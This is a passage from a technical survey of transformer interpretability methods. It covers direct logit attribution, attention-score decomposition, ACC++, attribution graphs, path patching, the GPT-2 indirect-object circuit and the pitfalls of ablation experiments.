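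The unembedding is only one of many components that read a head's output, however, so this method can attribute almost none of a prediction to a previous-token head that the prediction depends on. A head can also make the answer more likely without changing the answer's score, by lowering the scores of rival tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces scores rather than probabilities back through the network, so it misses suppressive heads, including some in the two-name task.

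### When later heads erase an output

Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to a head's output as if that output stayed in the residual stream until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a head for which this assumption was badly wrong. The model had only four layers and is now of historical interest, but the example is unusually clear.

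They tracked how much of the head's output h was still in the residual stream x at later layers:

projection ratio = xᵀ h / ‖h‖²

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means the stream has no component left in its direction. With layers numbered from 0, the ratio for one head in layer 0 stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the direction opposite to the first head's output, and together they typically removed about 91% of it. Janiak and colleagues then subtracted that output from the value inputs of these six heads. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were reading the output through their values and adding its negative. They may do this to free space in the stream after other components have used the information.

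Direct logit attribution counts the first head and the erasing heads separately. On 30 samples of text, their contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average. The total over all components is still correct, but the first head's term alone does not measure its effect on the prediction.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts that exploit this. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the layer-0 head strongly favoured "bottom" over "top". But its measured contribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so it wasn't responding to anything in the prompt. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of the four other heads they tested. They recommend trying prompts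 with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) confirms that the problem is worst for early layers and lists three sources of error. First, the final normalisation changes the size of contributions from one prediction to the next, though not their order within a single prediction. Second, later heads can amplify or cancel a head's output, sometimes so strongly that the direct score has the wrong sign. Third, an output may start to favour the answer only after an MLP has transformed it, which no linear calculation on the residual stream can detect.

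Oskin also measured how much of a vector's direction remains at the final readout in his main model. About a tenth remained for a vector written before the second layer, and up to eight tenths for one written in the last third of the network. The unembedding therefore mostly reads something other than what an early head wrote.

Even near the output, a component's contribution to a prediction differs from its effect on it. Removing 13 of this model's components was enough to change a prediction, although 53 accounted for 90% of it. The eight highest-ranked components could produce the prediction with every other head dimension and MLP neuron at that position set to zero. Eight random components could not do this for any of 115 predictions, so the ranking did pick out components that mattered.

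### Splitting an attention score

To find out how a head's output affects later attention, one has to trace it into a later head's attention score from token t to token s, x_tᵀ W_QK x_s. The QK matrix has singular directions that come in pairs:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The head responds when the stream at t points along u_k and the stream at s points along v_k, and σ_k is the strength of the response. Substituting this into the score gives one term per pair:

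score(t, s) = Σ_k (x_tᵀ u_k) σ_k (v_kᵀ x_s)

The stream x_t is itself the sum of the outputs o_i(t) that earlier components wrote at t. So the score splits further:

score(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_k (o_i(t)ᵀ u_k) σ_k (v_kᵀ x_s)

Each term is the contribution of one earlier component through one direction of the query. Splitting x_s in the same way gives the contributions of the components that wrote to the key side. Both splits are exact if the normalisation is held fixed.

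In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that looking at singular directions separately gave a much sparser picture than computing a single share for each component. They point out that most earlier heads write at least something into the query or key directions of any later head, so single shares would make nearly all of them appear connected. They studied GPT-2 small on the two-name task and, for each pair of tokens, discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. This typically left 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often just two or three. Which directions remained depended on the input, which a composition score ignores.

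### ACC++

Franco and Crovella developed the idea into a method called attention-causal communication (ACC) in 2025. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) revised it as ACC++. The method starts with one head that attends strongly from t to s, and searches for a small set of contributions that the head needs to attend that strongly.

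First, ACC++ lists candidate signals. A candidate is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of the head's singular directions, u_k u_kᵀ o_i(t). A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has 53 components before it (48 heads, four MLPs and the embedding) and 64 directions, which makes 3,392 candidates. The older method selected components and directions separately, which made its signals less precise.

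Next, it computes how much each candidate adds to the score of every token the head could attend to. The other tokens matter because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A candidate that adds 2 to the score of s and to every other score has no effect on attention.

ACC++ then ranks the candidates with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. It multiplies all the scores by a number r that rises from 0 to 1, and adds up how much each candidate pushes attention towards s along the way:

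credit_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(r) (C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(r)) dr

C_ij is what candidate i adds to the score of token j, and p_j(r) is the attention to j when all the scores are multiplied by r. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the score of s with the average it adds across all the tokens, so it is zero for a candidate that raises every score equally. The credits add up to the actual attention weight on s minus the weight s would get if attention were spread evenly.

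Finally, the method removes the candidate with the highest credit, recomputes the softmax, and repeats this until the attention weight on s falls below a threshold:

τ = k / n

Here n is the number of tokens the head could attend to. For the two-name task, Franco and colleagues set k to 2.5, so the search stops when s gets less than 2.5 times an even share. The removed candidates are the signals that ACC++ reports.

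Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, and s has a score of 6 while the others have 0, so the attention weight on s is 0.98. Two earlier heads each supply a signal that adds 3 points to the score, and each signal gets a credit of 0.44. ACC++ reports both because its threshold is 0.25. Removing one signal lowers the weight by 0.29, to 0.69, and removing the other as well lowers it by a further 0.59, to 0.10. The credits are therefore useful for ranking candidates, but they don't measure the effect of removing one.

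The search on the key side works the same way with the directions v_k. It removes a component's output along v_k at all the source tokens at once, since the head compares their keys. ACC++ builds a whole circuit from a single run of the model. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's score, explains where their heads attend, and then does the same for the heads whose signals it just found.

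The resulting circuits are much smaller than those of the older method. On the two-name task, the averages per prompt were:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Circuit size depends partly on the threshold k, which Franco and colleagues chose by inspecting the distribution of attention weights. A lower k gives larger circuits. But the smaller circuits matched published reference circuits about as well as the larger ones, which suggests that most of what ACC++ dropped was noise.

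Most of the signals used only one singular direction. To find out what the signals represent, Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each one from texts in which it was strong, and a judge model to test whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, because a description passes if it reliably beats chance. The largest of the three models also had the lowest share, which is discouraging.

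The search guarantees only that removing the signals from one head's input would reduce that head's attention, so Franco and colleagues also tested whether the signals affect the model's answers. Deleting sets of selected signals substantially changed performance on the two-name task, while deleting random signals had a much weaker effect. The deletions barely changed the residual stream, which kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the original, so general damage is unlikely to explain the result. This is evidence that the signals matter as a group on one task, but not that each individual connection does.

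Tracing each prompt separately showed that one head can perform the same function with different inputs, even though the weights connecting the heads are identical. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 small attends to "Kelly", where four earlier heads have written a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first of the two names, this signal isn't available, and the same head relies on more general cues about repeated structures.

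ACC++ explains why the name mover attends to "Kelly", but not what the model does with the value the head fetches there. It traces connections only into queries and keys, so it misses outputs that a later head reads through its values or that an MLP transforms. It also cannot trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph follows what attention moves, but its original form had the opposite gap. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025) introduced these graphs. It replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several later layers. The graph for a prompt has a node for every active feature, input token and likely next token, plus error nodes for the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

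In the basic version, attention patterns stay fixed at their values from the actual run. The connection from a feature i at token s to a feature j at token t is then

connection = z_i e_jᵀ P d_i

where z_i is how active the first feature is, d_i is the direction it writes and e_j is the direction the second feature reads. The matrix P adds up all the routes between them. For a route through one head it contains a_ts W_OV, and for a route through several heads it contains the product of such terms. With everything else held fixed, the connections into a feature add up to its input. To test a graph, a researcher has to change some features and rerun the model, which *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making these graphs, offers as a separate step.

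Since P combines all the heads, the graph doesn't show which heads moved the information or why they attended where they did. For many prompts, this leaves out the most important part. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if earlier text mentions an Aunt Sally. The original graph had a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but didn't show why the model had picked that token.

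In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added features of the attention layers' outputs to the graphs. These features showed which layer and position each step occurred in, but didn't help explain the attention patterns. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that several heads often carry a feature together. When the researchers forced each feature through a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce a layer equally well. So explaining where one head attends may explain only part of how a feature moves.

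Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing information in two parts. The first, QK attribution, divides an attention score among pairs of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which gives a list of active features at both tokens, and multiplied out the score:

score(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_j z_i(t) z_j(s) d_iᵀ W_QK d_j + terms for biases and errors

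The sum is exact because the last terms cover whatever the autoencoders miss. ACC++ splits the same score by component and direction, whereas QK attribution splits it by features that already have descriptions.

The second part measures how much each head contributes to a connection. Counting every route between distant layers would be impractical, since their number grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore put features at every layer, so that each connection spans only one. For a feature i at s and a feature j at t in the next layer, the contribution of a head is

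head loading = z_i(s) z_j(t) (d_jᵀ W_OV d_i) a_ts

The disadvantage is that the connections now pass through real MLPs instead of transcoders, so they are linear approximations that may hold only for the prompt at hand.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to "Sally" partly because the features at both tokens were about names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features at "Sally", but only in the heads' attention computation. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to suppress the features in roughly 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads began attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. An attribution made with fixed attention patterns cannot predict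 that other heads will change their attention in this way.

The extension was most informative for questions such as whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. The original graph traced both answers back to broadly similar features at "banana", so it didn't explain the difference. The head loadings showed that different heads had fetched the information. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and their output activated features for plausible statements. Others attended there when the colour didn't match, and their output activated features for false statements. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Much of the information the model gets from the fetched value therefore seems to depend on which head fetched it, and a decoder applied to the stream at "banana" wouldn't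 show this.

QK attribution explains attention scores, not attention weights, so a researcher still has to check by hand whether a head attended to one token because another had a low score. Error terms can also hide important steps. Kamath and colleagues found that, in a multiple-choice question, heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there, but couldn't fully trace how the model computed that feature.

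*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does similar accounting with the pieces of its weight decomposition instead of features. It multiplies one piece's activation by the gradient of a second piece's activation with respect to the first's. Ordinary gradients would mix direct effects with effects that pass through intermediate components, so the method controls which paths the gradient can follow.

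### One graph for heads and MLPs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, need neither learned features nor a replacement for the MLPs. They treat heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation:

output = Σ_i φ(S)_i U_i

In an attention head, i runs over source tokens, φ is the softmax, and U_i is token i's value vector multiplied by the output matrix. In an MLP, i runs over neurons, φ is the activation function, and U_i is the vector neuron i writes. Fixing every φ(S) at what it was in the actual run turns the whole model into a linear graph.

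The UNPACK algorithm starts with the direct logit attribution of every component and passes this credit backwards. It divides a head's credit among the source tokens according to how much each value contributed to the head's output. It then splits each token's credit equally among the query, key and value, and divides each third among the earlier components that wrote that input. For an MLP, it divides the credit first among neurons and then among the components that supplied their input. This continues back to the token embeddings.

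The equal thirds are a convention, and dividing credit also becomes a problem when contributions cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9, the total is 1, so dividing a credit of 1 in proportion would give them credits of 10 and −9. Such errors would multiply over many layers. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute values. Here it divides by 15.2 instead of 1, giving credits of 0.66 and −0.59. These are small, but they add up to 0.07 instead of 1. Oskin found a lot of cancellation, so this adjustment probably applies often, although Chen and colleagues report stable results across the settings they tried.

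They compared the graph with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small by path patching, which replaces a component's output only as one reader receives it. On 100 prompts of the two-name task, Chen and colleagues started from a head in the circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed one of its inputs, leaving out layer 0:

| Input of the later head | Earlier heads | Median rank | Appeared in |
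|---|---|---|---|
| Queries of name movers | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| Keys of name movers | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% |
| Values of S-inhibition heads | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| Values of S-inhibition heads | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Keys of induction heads | Previous-token | 3 | 98% |

Path patching had established all of these links except the one into the name movers' keys, which is included for comparison. UNPACK ranked the established links near the top and distinguished a name mover's queries from its keys. It also did well on links into values, where the projection kernel had done little better than chance.

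Chen and colleagues ran a broader test on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component fed all the later heads or all the later MLPs, then subtracted its output from the inputs of those heads or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the drop in prediction quality. The test combines a component's connections to all later heads or all later MLPs, so it provides little evidence about any single connection.

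Components in layer 0 were an exception. Including them pushed some of the established links down the ranking. To test whether these components were related to the task, Chen and colleagues ran prompts with three different names, so that no name repeated. Most of the heads that path patching had identified now appeared much less often among the inputs, with drops of 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6, while the layer-0 components appeared as often as before. The layer-0 components seem to act like a constant that the model adds to every prompt, so their contribution is large but has little to do with choosing the right name.

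Chen and colleagues could make this distinction only because they had a second set of prompts that matched the first but removed the task. They also traced a task in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, but they had no matching prompts for it, so they could not tell from the graph alone which large contributions were specific to the task.

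## Ablating a value and the paths that carry it

An attribution describes a single run of the model. To find out what would have happened with a different value, a researcher has to replace an activation, let the model recompute what comes after it, and compare the result with the original run. She has to choose which activation to replace, what to replace it with, and which later components are allowed to respond to the change.

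### Where to cut

A researcher can intervene at several points between a stored value and a component that reads it:

| What she replaces | What changes directly |
|---|---|
| The stored value at token s | The head's output at every token that attends to s |
| One attention edge, from t to s | The head's output at t only |
| The whole head output at t | The input of every later component at t |
| The head output as one reader receives it | The input of that reader only |
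| One direction of the head output | Only the part of the readers' input along that direction |

Replacing the stored value v_s with some v′ leaves the keys alone, so the head attends exactly as before. Its output at each token t changes by

a_ts W_O (v′ − v_s)

Ablating a value tests whether anything later in the text depends on it. With grouped-query attention, the ablation also affects every other head that shares the value.

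Cutting one edge tests whether token t depends on getting the value directly from token s. In attention knockout, the researcher sets the attention score from t to s to minus infinity, so the softmax gives s a weight of zero and scales up the other weights. Deleting s from the cache has the same effect, but knockout changes the weights only at t. Other tokens can still attend to s, and t may get the same information from one of them. Cutting an edge in only one head may therefore have little effect even if the information matters, so researchers often cut it in many heads at once.

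Replacing the whole head output affects all its readers at once. If the prediction changes, at least one reader must have responded, but the result doesn't show which. Replacing the output for only one reader can show whether that reader responded.

To cut along a single direction, given by a unit vector u, she replaces the head output h with

h + u uᵀ (h′ − h)

where h′ is the output from another run. This tests whether that part of the output matters, and she can combine it with any choice of readers, as *Talking Heads* does on the two-name task.

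### What to put in its place

Suppose a head writes 10 to one coordinate on every text, and +1 or −1 to another, depending on which of two names comes first. A later unit works only if the first coordinate is above 8. Replacing the head's output with zero stops this unit, so the head seems very important, although the first coordinate carries no information about the text. Replacing the output with its average, (10, 0), removes only the information about the names. If the output is (10, +1), replacing it with (10, −1) from a text with the names in the opposite order reverses that information.

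These are called zero, mean and resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero is not a special activation value. They consider the mean slightly more principled, but generally recommend copying activations from a run on a different prompt. This tends to keep the model closer to its normal states because the replacement is an activation the model has produced, whereas the head in the example never writes the average (10, 0).

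Copying from another prompt also lets a researcher choose what to change. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", she can take activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. She could instead use an Italian version of the sentence to change the language and keep the landmark. But the experiment can't detect components that respond the same way to both prompts. If she compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", she will miss any component that detects only that the sentence is about a political leader.

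Mean ablation involves a similar choice, because the average depends on the texts that go into it. If every text repeats a name, the average output still contains the information that some name is repeated.

### Total, direct and path-specific effects

Let Y be the measured result, such as the difference between two next-token scores. The total effect of replacing h with h′ is

total effect = Y(every reader receives h′) − Y(every reader receives h)

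Everything after the head is recomputed in both cases. A path-specific effect is the change in Y when only the chosen routes carry h′ and all other routes carry h. A direct effect is the path-specific effect of the route that goes straight to the component of interest.

For the units C1 and C2 from the earlier example, the two path-specific effects cancel, so the total effect is zero. These effects add up because both units are linear, but in general path-specific effects don't. For example, if a neuron fires when either of two inputs is present, cutting one route has no effect, but cutting both turns the neuron off.

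*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives a general way to separate the routes. When several components use the same output, each gets its own copy of everything that produced that output. Every route in the expanded network then starts from its own copy of the input, so one can change the text in some copies and leave the others alone. The number of copies grows very quickly with depth, so testing a few routes at a time is more practical.

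### Path patching

Path patching measures the effect of one component, the sender, through one input of another, the receiver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the version below, which takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record all activations.
2. Do the same with a counterfactual prompt, which differs in the information under study.
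3. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the counterfactual run and hold every other head's output at its original value. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation, and save what the receiver's query, key or value becomes.
4. Run the original prompt once more and replace only that query, key or value with the saved one. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference, which is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's.

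Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks routes to the receiver that pass through another head. It doesn't block routes through MLPs, so a "direct" effect in this sense may include a change that an MLP made to the sender's output. Direct logit attribution would not count such a change.

Unlike replacing the whole head output, the method can distinguish between two arrangements. In the first, component A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B also reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal.

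Published versions of the method differ in what they hold fixed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines path patching for any set of senders, receivers and frozen components, and notes that simpler experiments freeze nothing. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) used path patching to connect pairs of heads in current models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their formulas don't freeze the heads in between, so a strong connection between two heads may run through a third. They also replace the receiver's whole output, so the result doesn't show whether the receiver read the sender through its queries, keys or values.

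### The circuit for the two-name task

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit that several methods in earlier sections were compared with. They studied how GPT-2 small completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit is still a standard test case.

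For the counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. They then worked backwards from the prediction.

When Wang and colleagues took the final scores as the receiver, they found that replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) at the last token greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. When the researchers applied these heads' OV matrices to names, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the score of the name they attended to, so replacing them increased the logit difference.

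Next, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend. For example, with head 8.6 as the sender and the name movers' queries as the receivers, the query of head 9.9 changes in step 3 of the algorithm only because of head 8.6's new output. In step 4, head 9.9 uses this query with its normal keys and values. Patching any of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) in this way significantly reduced the logit difference. When they patched all four into the queries together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these heads "S-inhibition heads" because the heads inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence.

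This is good evidence that the name movers use the S-inhibition heads' output in their queries, but it does not show that they use it only there. Wang and colleagues did not study the name movers' values further, because those seemed simply to copy names. They also did not study the keys, because "Mary" appears too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task.

### What the S-inhibition heads contribute

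The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first appeared. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' whole outputs with outputs from carefully altered sentences. For example, in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but it first appears in the other position. The logit differences after each replacement were:

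| Repeated name, according to the new output | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the right name but the opposite position, the model favoured "John". The results fit a simple formula quite well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The position matters more than twice as much as the name. A decoder that found only "John" in these outputs would correctly identify the name but miss the position.

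The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so another component must bring the position of the first "John" there. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads that do this. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs indicating a different position had at least 88% of the effect of replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. When the new outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8%. These heads therefore supply the position, and the S-inhibition heads presumably get the name directly from the second "John".

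The induction heads depend in turn on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, whose outputs they read through their keys. The Ada Lovelace example has the same connection, but its induction head raised the score of the next word. Here, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position. This use could not have been inferred from the type of head.

A head's effect can also depend on which input of a later head receives its output. The duplicate-token heads helped the model choose the right name by affecting the S-inhibition heads' values. In a separate experiment on the keys, two of the duplicate-token heads appeared to have the opposite effect. Replacing these heads' whole output would measure only the combined effect.

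Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. The model detects the wrong answer by its repetition, so repeating the right answer should cause errors. When they inserted a short sentence about Mary (such as "Mary had a good day") before the one in which John gives something away, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself explain the errors. They admit that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

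### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying counterfactual activations into a normal run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the original activations were necessary. The reverse, which they call denoising, tests whether normal activations are sufficient to restore the answer in a counterfactual run. They show with a small example that the two methods can identify different components.

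Suppose components A and B feed component C, which produces the answer. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If C needs just one, noising either has no visible effect, because the other is enough, while denoising either restores the answer. A researcher who uses only one of these methods can therefore miss both A and B.

Denoising a late component can also make the model seem to need less than it does. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is sufficient to recover the answer because that output already reflects what the head did, but the head is still necessary in a normal run.

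In GPT-2 small, the three name movers contribute a large part of the answer in a normal run, but removing them all at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't show that a head's output goes unused.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their 26 heads were sufficient. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages over the counterfactual sentences, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit that left out both the backup heads and the two heads that work against the answer came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. So a circuit can perform the task well and still leave out components that the model would use if others failed.

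To look for such omissions, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. Removing random selections or whole classes of heads gave similar results in both. But a search for the worst case found selections for which the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit does not include.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) notes that head ablation still mostly tests whether a head is necessary. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether heads are sufficient. They gave language models lists of facts and rules and studied the tokens where the models selected what to apply next. To find the relevant heads, they copied one head's output at a time from a normal run into a run with altered facts or rules. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying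 one head's output alone raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

They then set the outputs of the most important heads, about 3% of the total, to zero. The share of correct reasoning steps fell nearly to zero in all four models they tested, while removing 3% of heads at random did much less damage. The important heads were therefore necessary for this kind of reasoning. Removing them also lowered scores on a general knowledge test more than removing random heads did, so they were not specific to this reasoning.

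### Ablating composition in small models

Small attention-only models make it easier to test one kind of composition at a time. In Adhikari's two-layer model, the first head is the only component before the second head, so each subtraction described earlier zero-ablates a single path, with no other heads to hold fixed.

The model had no MLPs or normalisation, and there were only 60 possible inputs. The earlier drops in accuracy would correspond to about 60 of these inputs for the queries, 56 for the values and 16 for the keys. The paper's abstract says the model combines information "primarily through query-key interactions", but this fits the results poorly, since the values mattered far more than the keys. In the body, Adhikari concludes that the model relies on Q- and V-composition.

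Without the first head's contribution to the queries, accuracy was close to zero. Guessing between the two names in the input would have been more accurate, so the ablation made the model consistently wrong rather than just leaving the second head uninformed. Mean or resample ablation might have given a smaller drop.

Adhikari also trained a one-layer model with two heads, which cannot compose because they are in the same layer. This model still solved the task perfectly. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's. The ablations thus show which connections the two-layer model depends on, but the task doesn't require any of them.

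Elhage and colleagues used a different kind of ablation to check their conclusion that V-composition mattered little in their two-layer model. The composition scores compared one pair of heads at a time, so many weak connections might still have mattered together. Removing the heads would not have tested this, because a head's output also affects the prediction directly and changes where later heads attend.

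Let x be the token embeddings, and let H₁ and H₂ stand for what the heads in each layer do to their input when the attention weights are fixed. The final residual stream is then

x + H₁x + H₂x + H₂H₁x

Only the last term involves V-composition. The model never computes this term separately, so there is no activation to set to zero. Elhage and colleagues isolated it by running the model four times:

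1. Run the model normally and save all the attention weights.
2. Run it with those weights and save each head's output, but add zero to the stream instead. The final stream is x.
3. Run it again with the same weights. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the second run. The final stream is x + H₁x + H₂x.
4. Repeat this, adding the outputs saved in the third run. The final stream now includes H₂H₁x as well.

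The difference in loss between the last two runs is the benefit of adding V-composition when everything else is already present. For a deeper model, one repeats the procedure, each time including paths through one more head.

The benefit was small, as the weights had suggested. The error in the composition diagram doesn't affect this result, and Olah says it affected no other diagram. The result doesn't apply to Q- or K-composition, because the saved attention weights already include their effects. For example, the induction heads still attend to the right tokens in every run. Elhage and colleagues expected that V-composition might matter more in larger models, and Adhikari's result shows that it can matter a great deal even in a tiny one.

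### Removal and substitution

If removing a value makes a model worse, the model relied on having something in that place, but not necessarily on that particular value. A researcher can test this by substituting a value that is valid but wrong, such as one from another text.

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, made this comparison in video models, which store information about earlier frames and retrieve it later. They replaced only the retrieved content at one step and left the query, the selected memory locations and all earlier computation unchanged. This is like replacing a value while keeping the attention weights fixed. They measured how much of the memory's benefit survived:

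recovery = (score with substitute − score without content) / (score with correct memory − score without content)

A recovery of 1 means the substitute works as well as the correct memory, and 0 means it works no better than having no content. The last row below follows from the reported scores.

| Model | Substitute | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, predicts later states of a scene | Memory from another scene | 93% |
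| DINO-WM | Average of memories from training | 102% |
| WorldMem, generates Minecraft video | Another place on the same route | 94% |
| WorldMem | Another route in a different landscape | 44% |
| SAM 2, follows an object through a video | Memory of another object | about 1% |

Memory reduced DINO-WM's error from 0.851 to 0.456 when the model returned to a place it had seen before. Setting the memory to zero removed nearly all of this benefit, but an average of unrelated memories helped just as much as the real one. The loss from zeroing therefore does not show that the model was recalling the place.

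Tiwari and colleagues suggest that DINO-WM's memory mainly improves the current representation in a general way. When they gradually moved the substitute away from the memories used in training, recovery fell from 102% to 1%. Recovery also collapsed when they changed the substitute's direction but not its length. A single fixed vector optimised to reduce the error recovered only 40%, so constant inputs don't all work equally well.

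SAM 2 needed the right content in its memory. Its score for outlining the object was 0.926 with the correct memory, 0.182 with the memory of another object and 0.173 with zeros. Removing the memory would have made both DINO-WM and SAM 2 look dependent on the stored content, but substituting another memory showed that only SAM 2 was. The SAM 2 result comes from only ten videos, and in two of them the model could follow the object without the correct memory.

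SAM 2 also stores a separate summary of each object. Substituting the wrong summary made no difference in these videos, where the object was usually visible. In a harder test, where an object had disappeared and come back, the same substitution lowered the score from 0.459 to 0.385. A model can therefore use a stored value on only some inputs.

These are video models, and Tiwari and colleagues leave the key-value caches of language models to future work. The equivalent test for the story about drinks would replace the value at "coffee" first with the value at "tea" from a matching story, then with an average over many drinks, and then with zero. If only zero changed the answer, the model would need some value there, but not one that identified the drink. If the value from the other story changed the answer to "tea", the model would be using the value to identify the drink.

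## How ablation results can mislead

An ablation can lower a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the information in a head's output, or leave performance almost unchanged even though the model uses that output. Some of these errors come from the code or the choice of measure, and others from how the rest of the network responds.

### Removing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, the joined mixtures of a layer's 12 heads form a list of 768 numbers, and multiplying it by the output matrix gives another list of the same length. Code that sets the first 64 numbers to zero runs without an error on either list, but it removes one head only if applied before the multiplication. If applied afterwards, it removes 64 coordinates of the layer's output, to which all 12 heads have contributed.

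Huang found this mistake in an existing program and tested how much it matters. The task was to continue repeated sequences of four words. Huang measured how much removing each of the 144 heads lowered the log-probability of the right word, using both the wrong ablation and the correct one. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.057, and the five most important heads were entirely different. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001.

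The wrong version still produces a plausible ranking of heads, so the results alone don't reveal the error. Huang addresses this with automatic checks that run before the experiment. They confirm that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's part of the input to the output matrix, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

### Measures that hide an effect

GPT-2 small continued 99.5% of the word sequences correctly but got none of Huang's addition problems right. Removing a head therefore can't lower its accuracy on the addition problems, and on the word sequences it can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. The log-probability of the right answer can fall in both cases.

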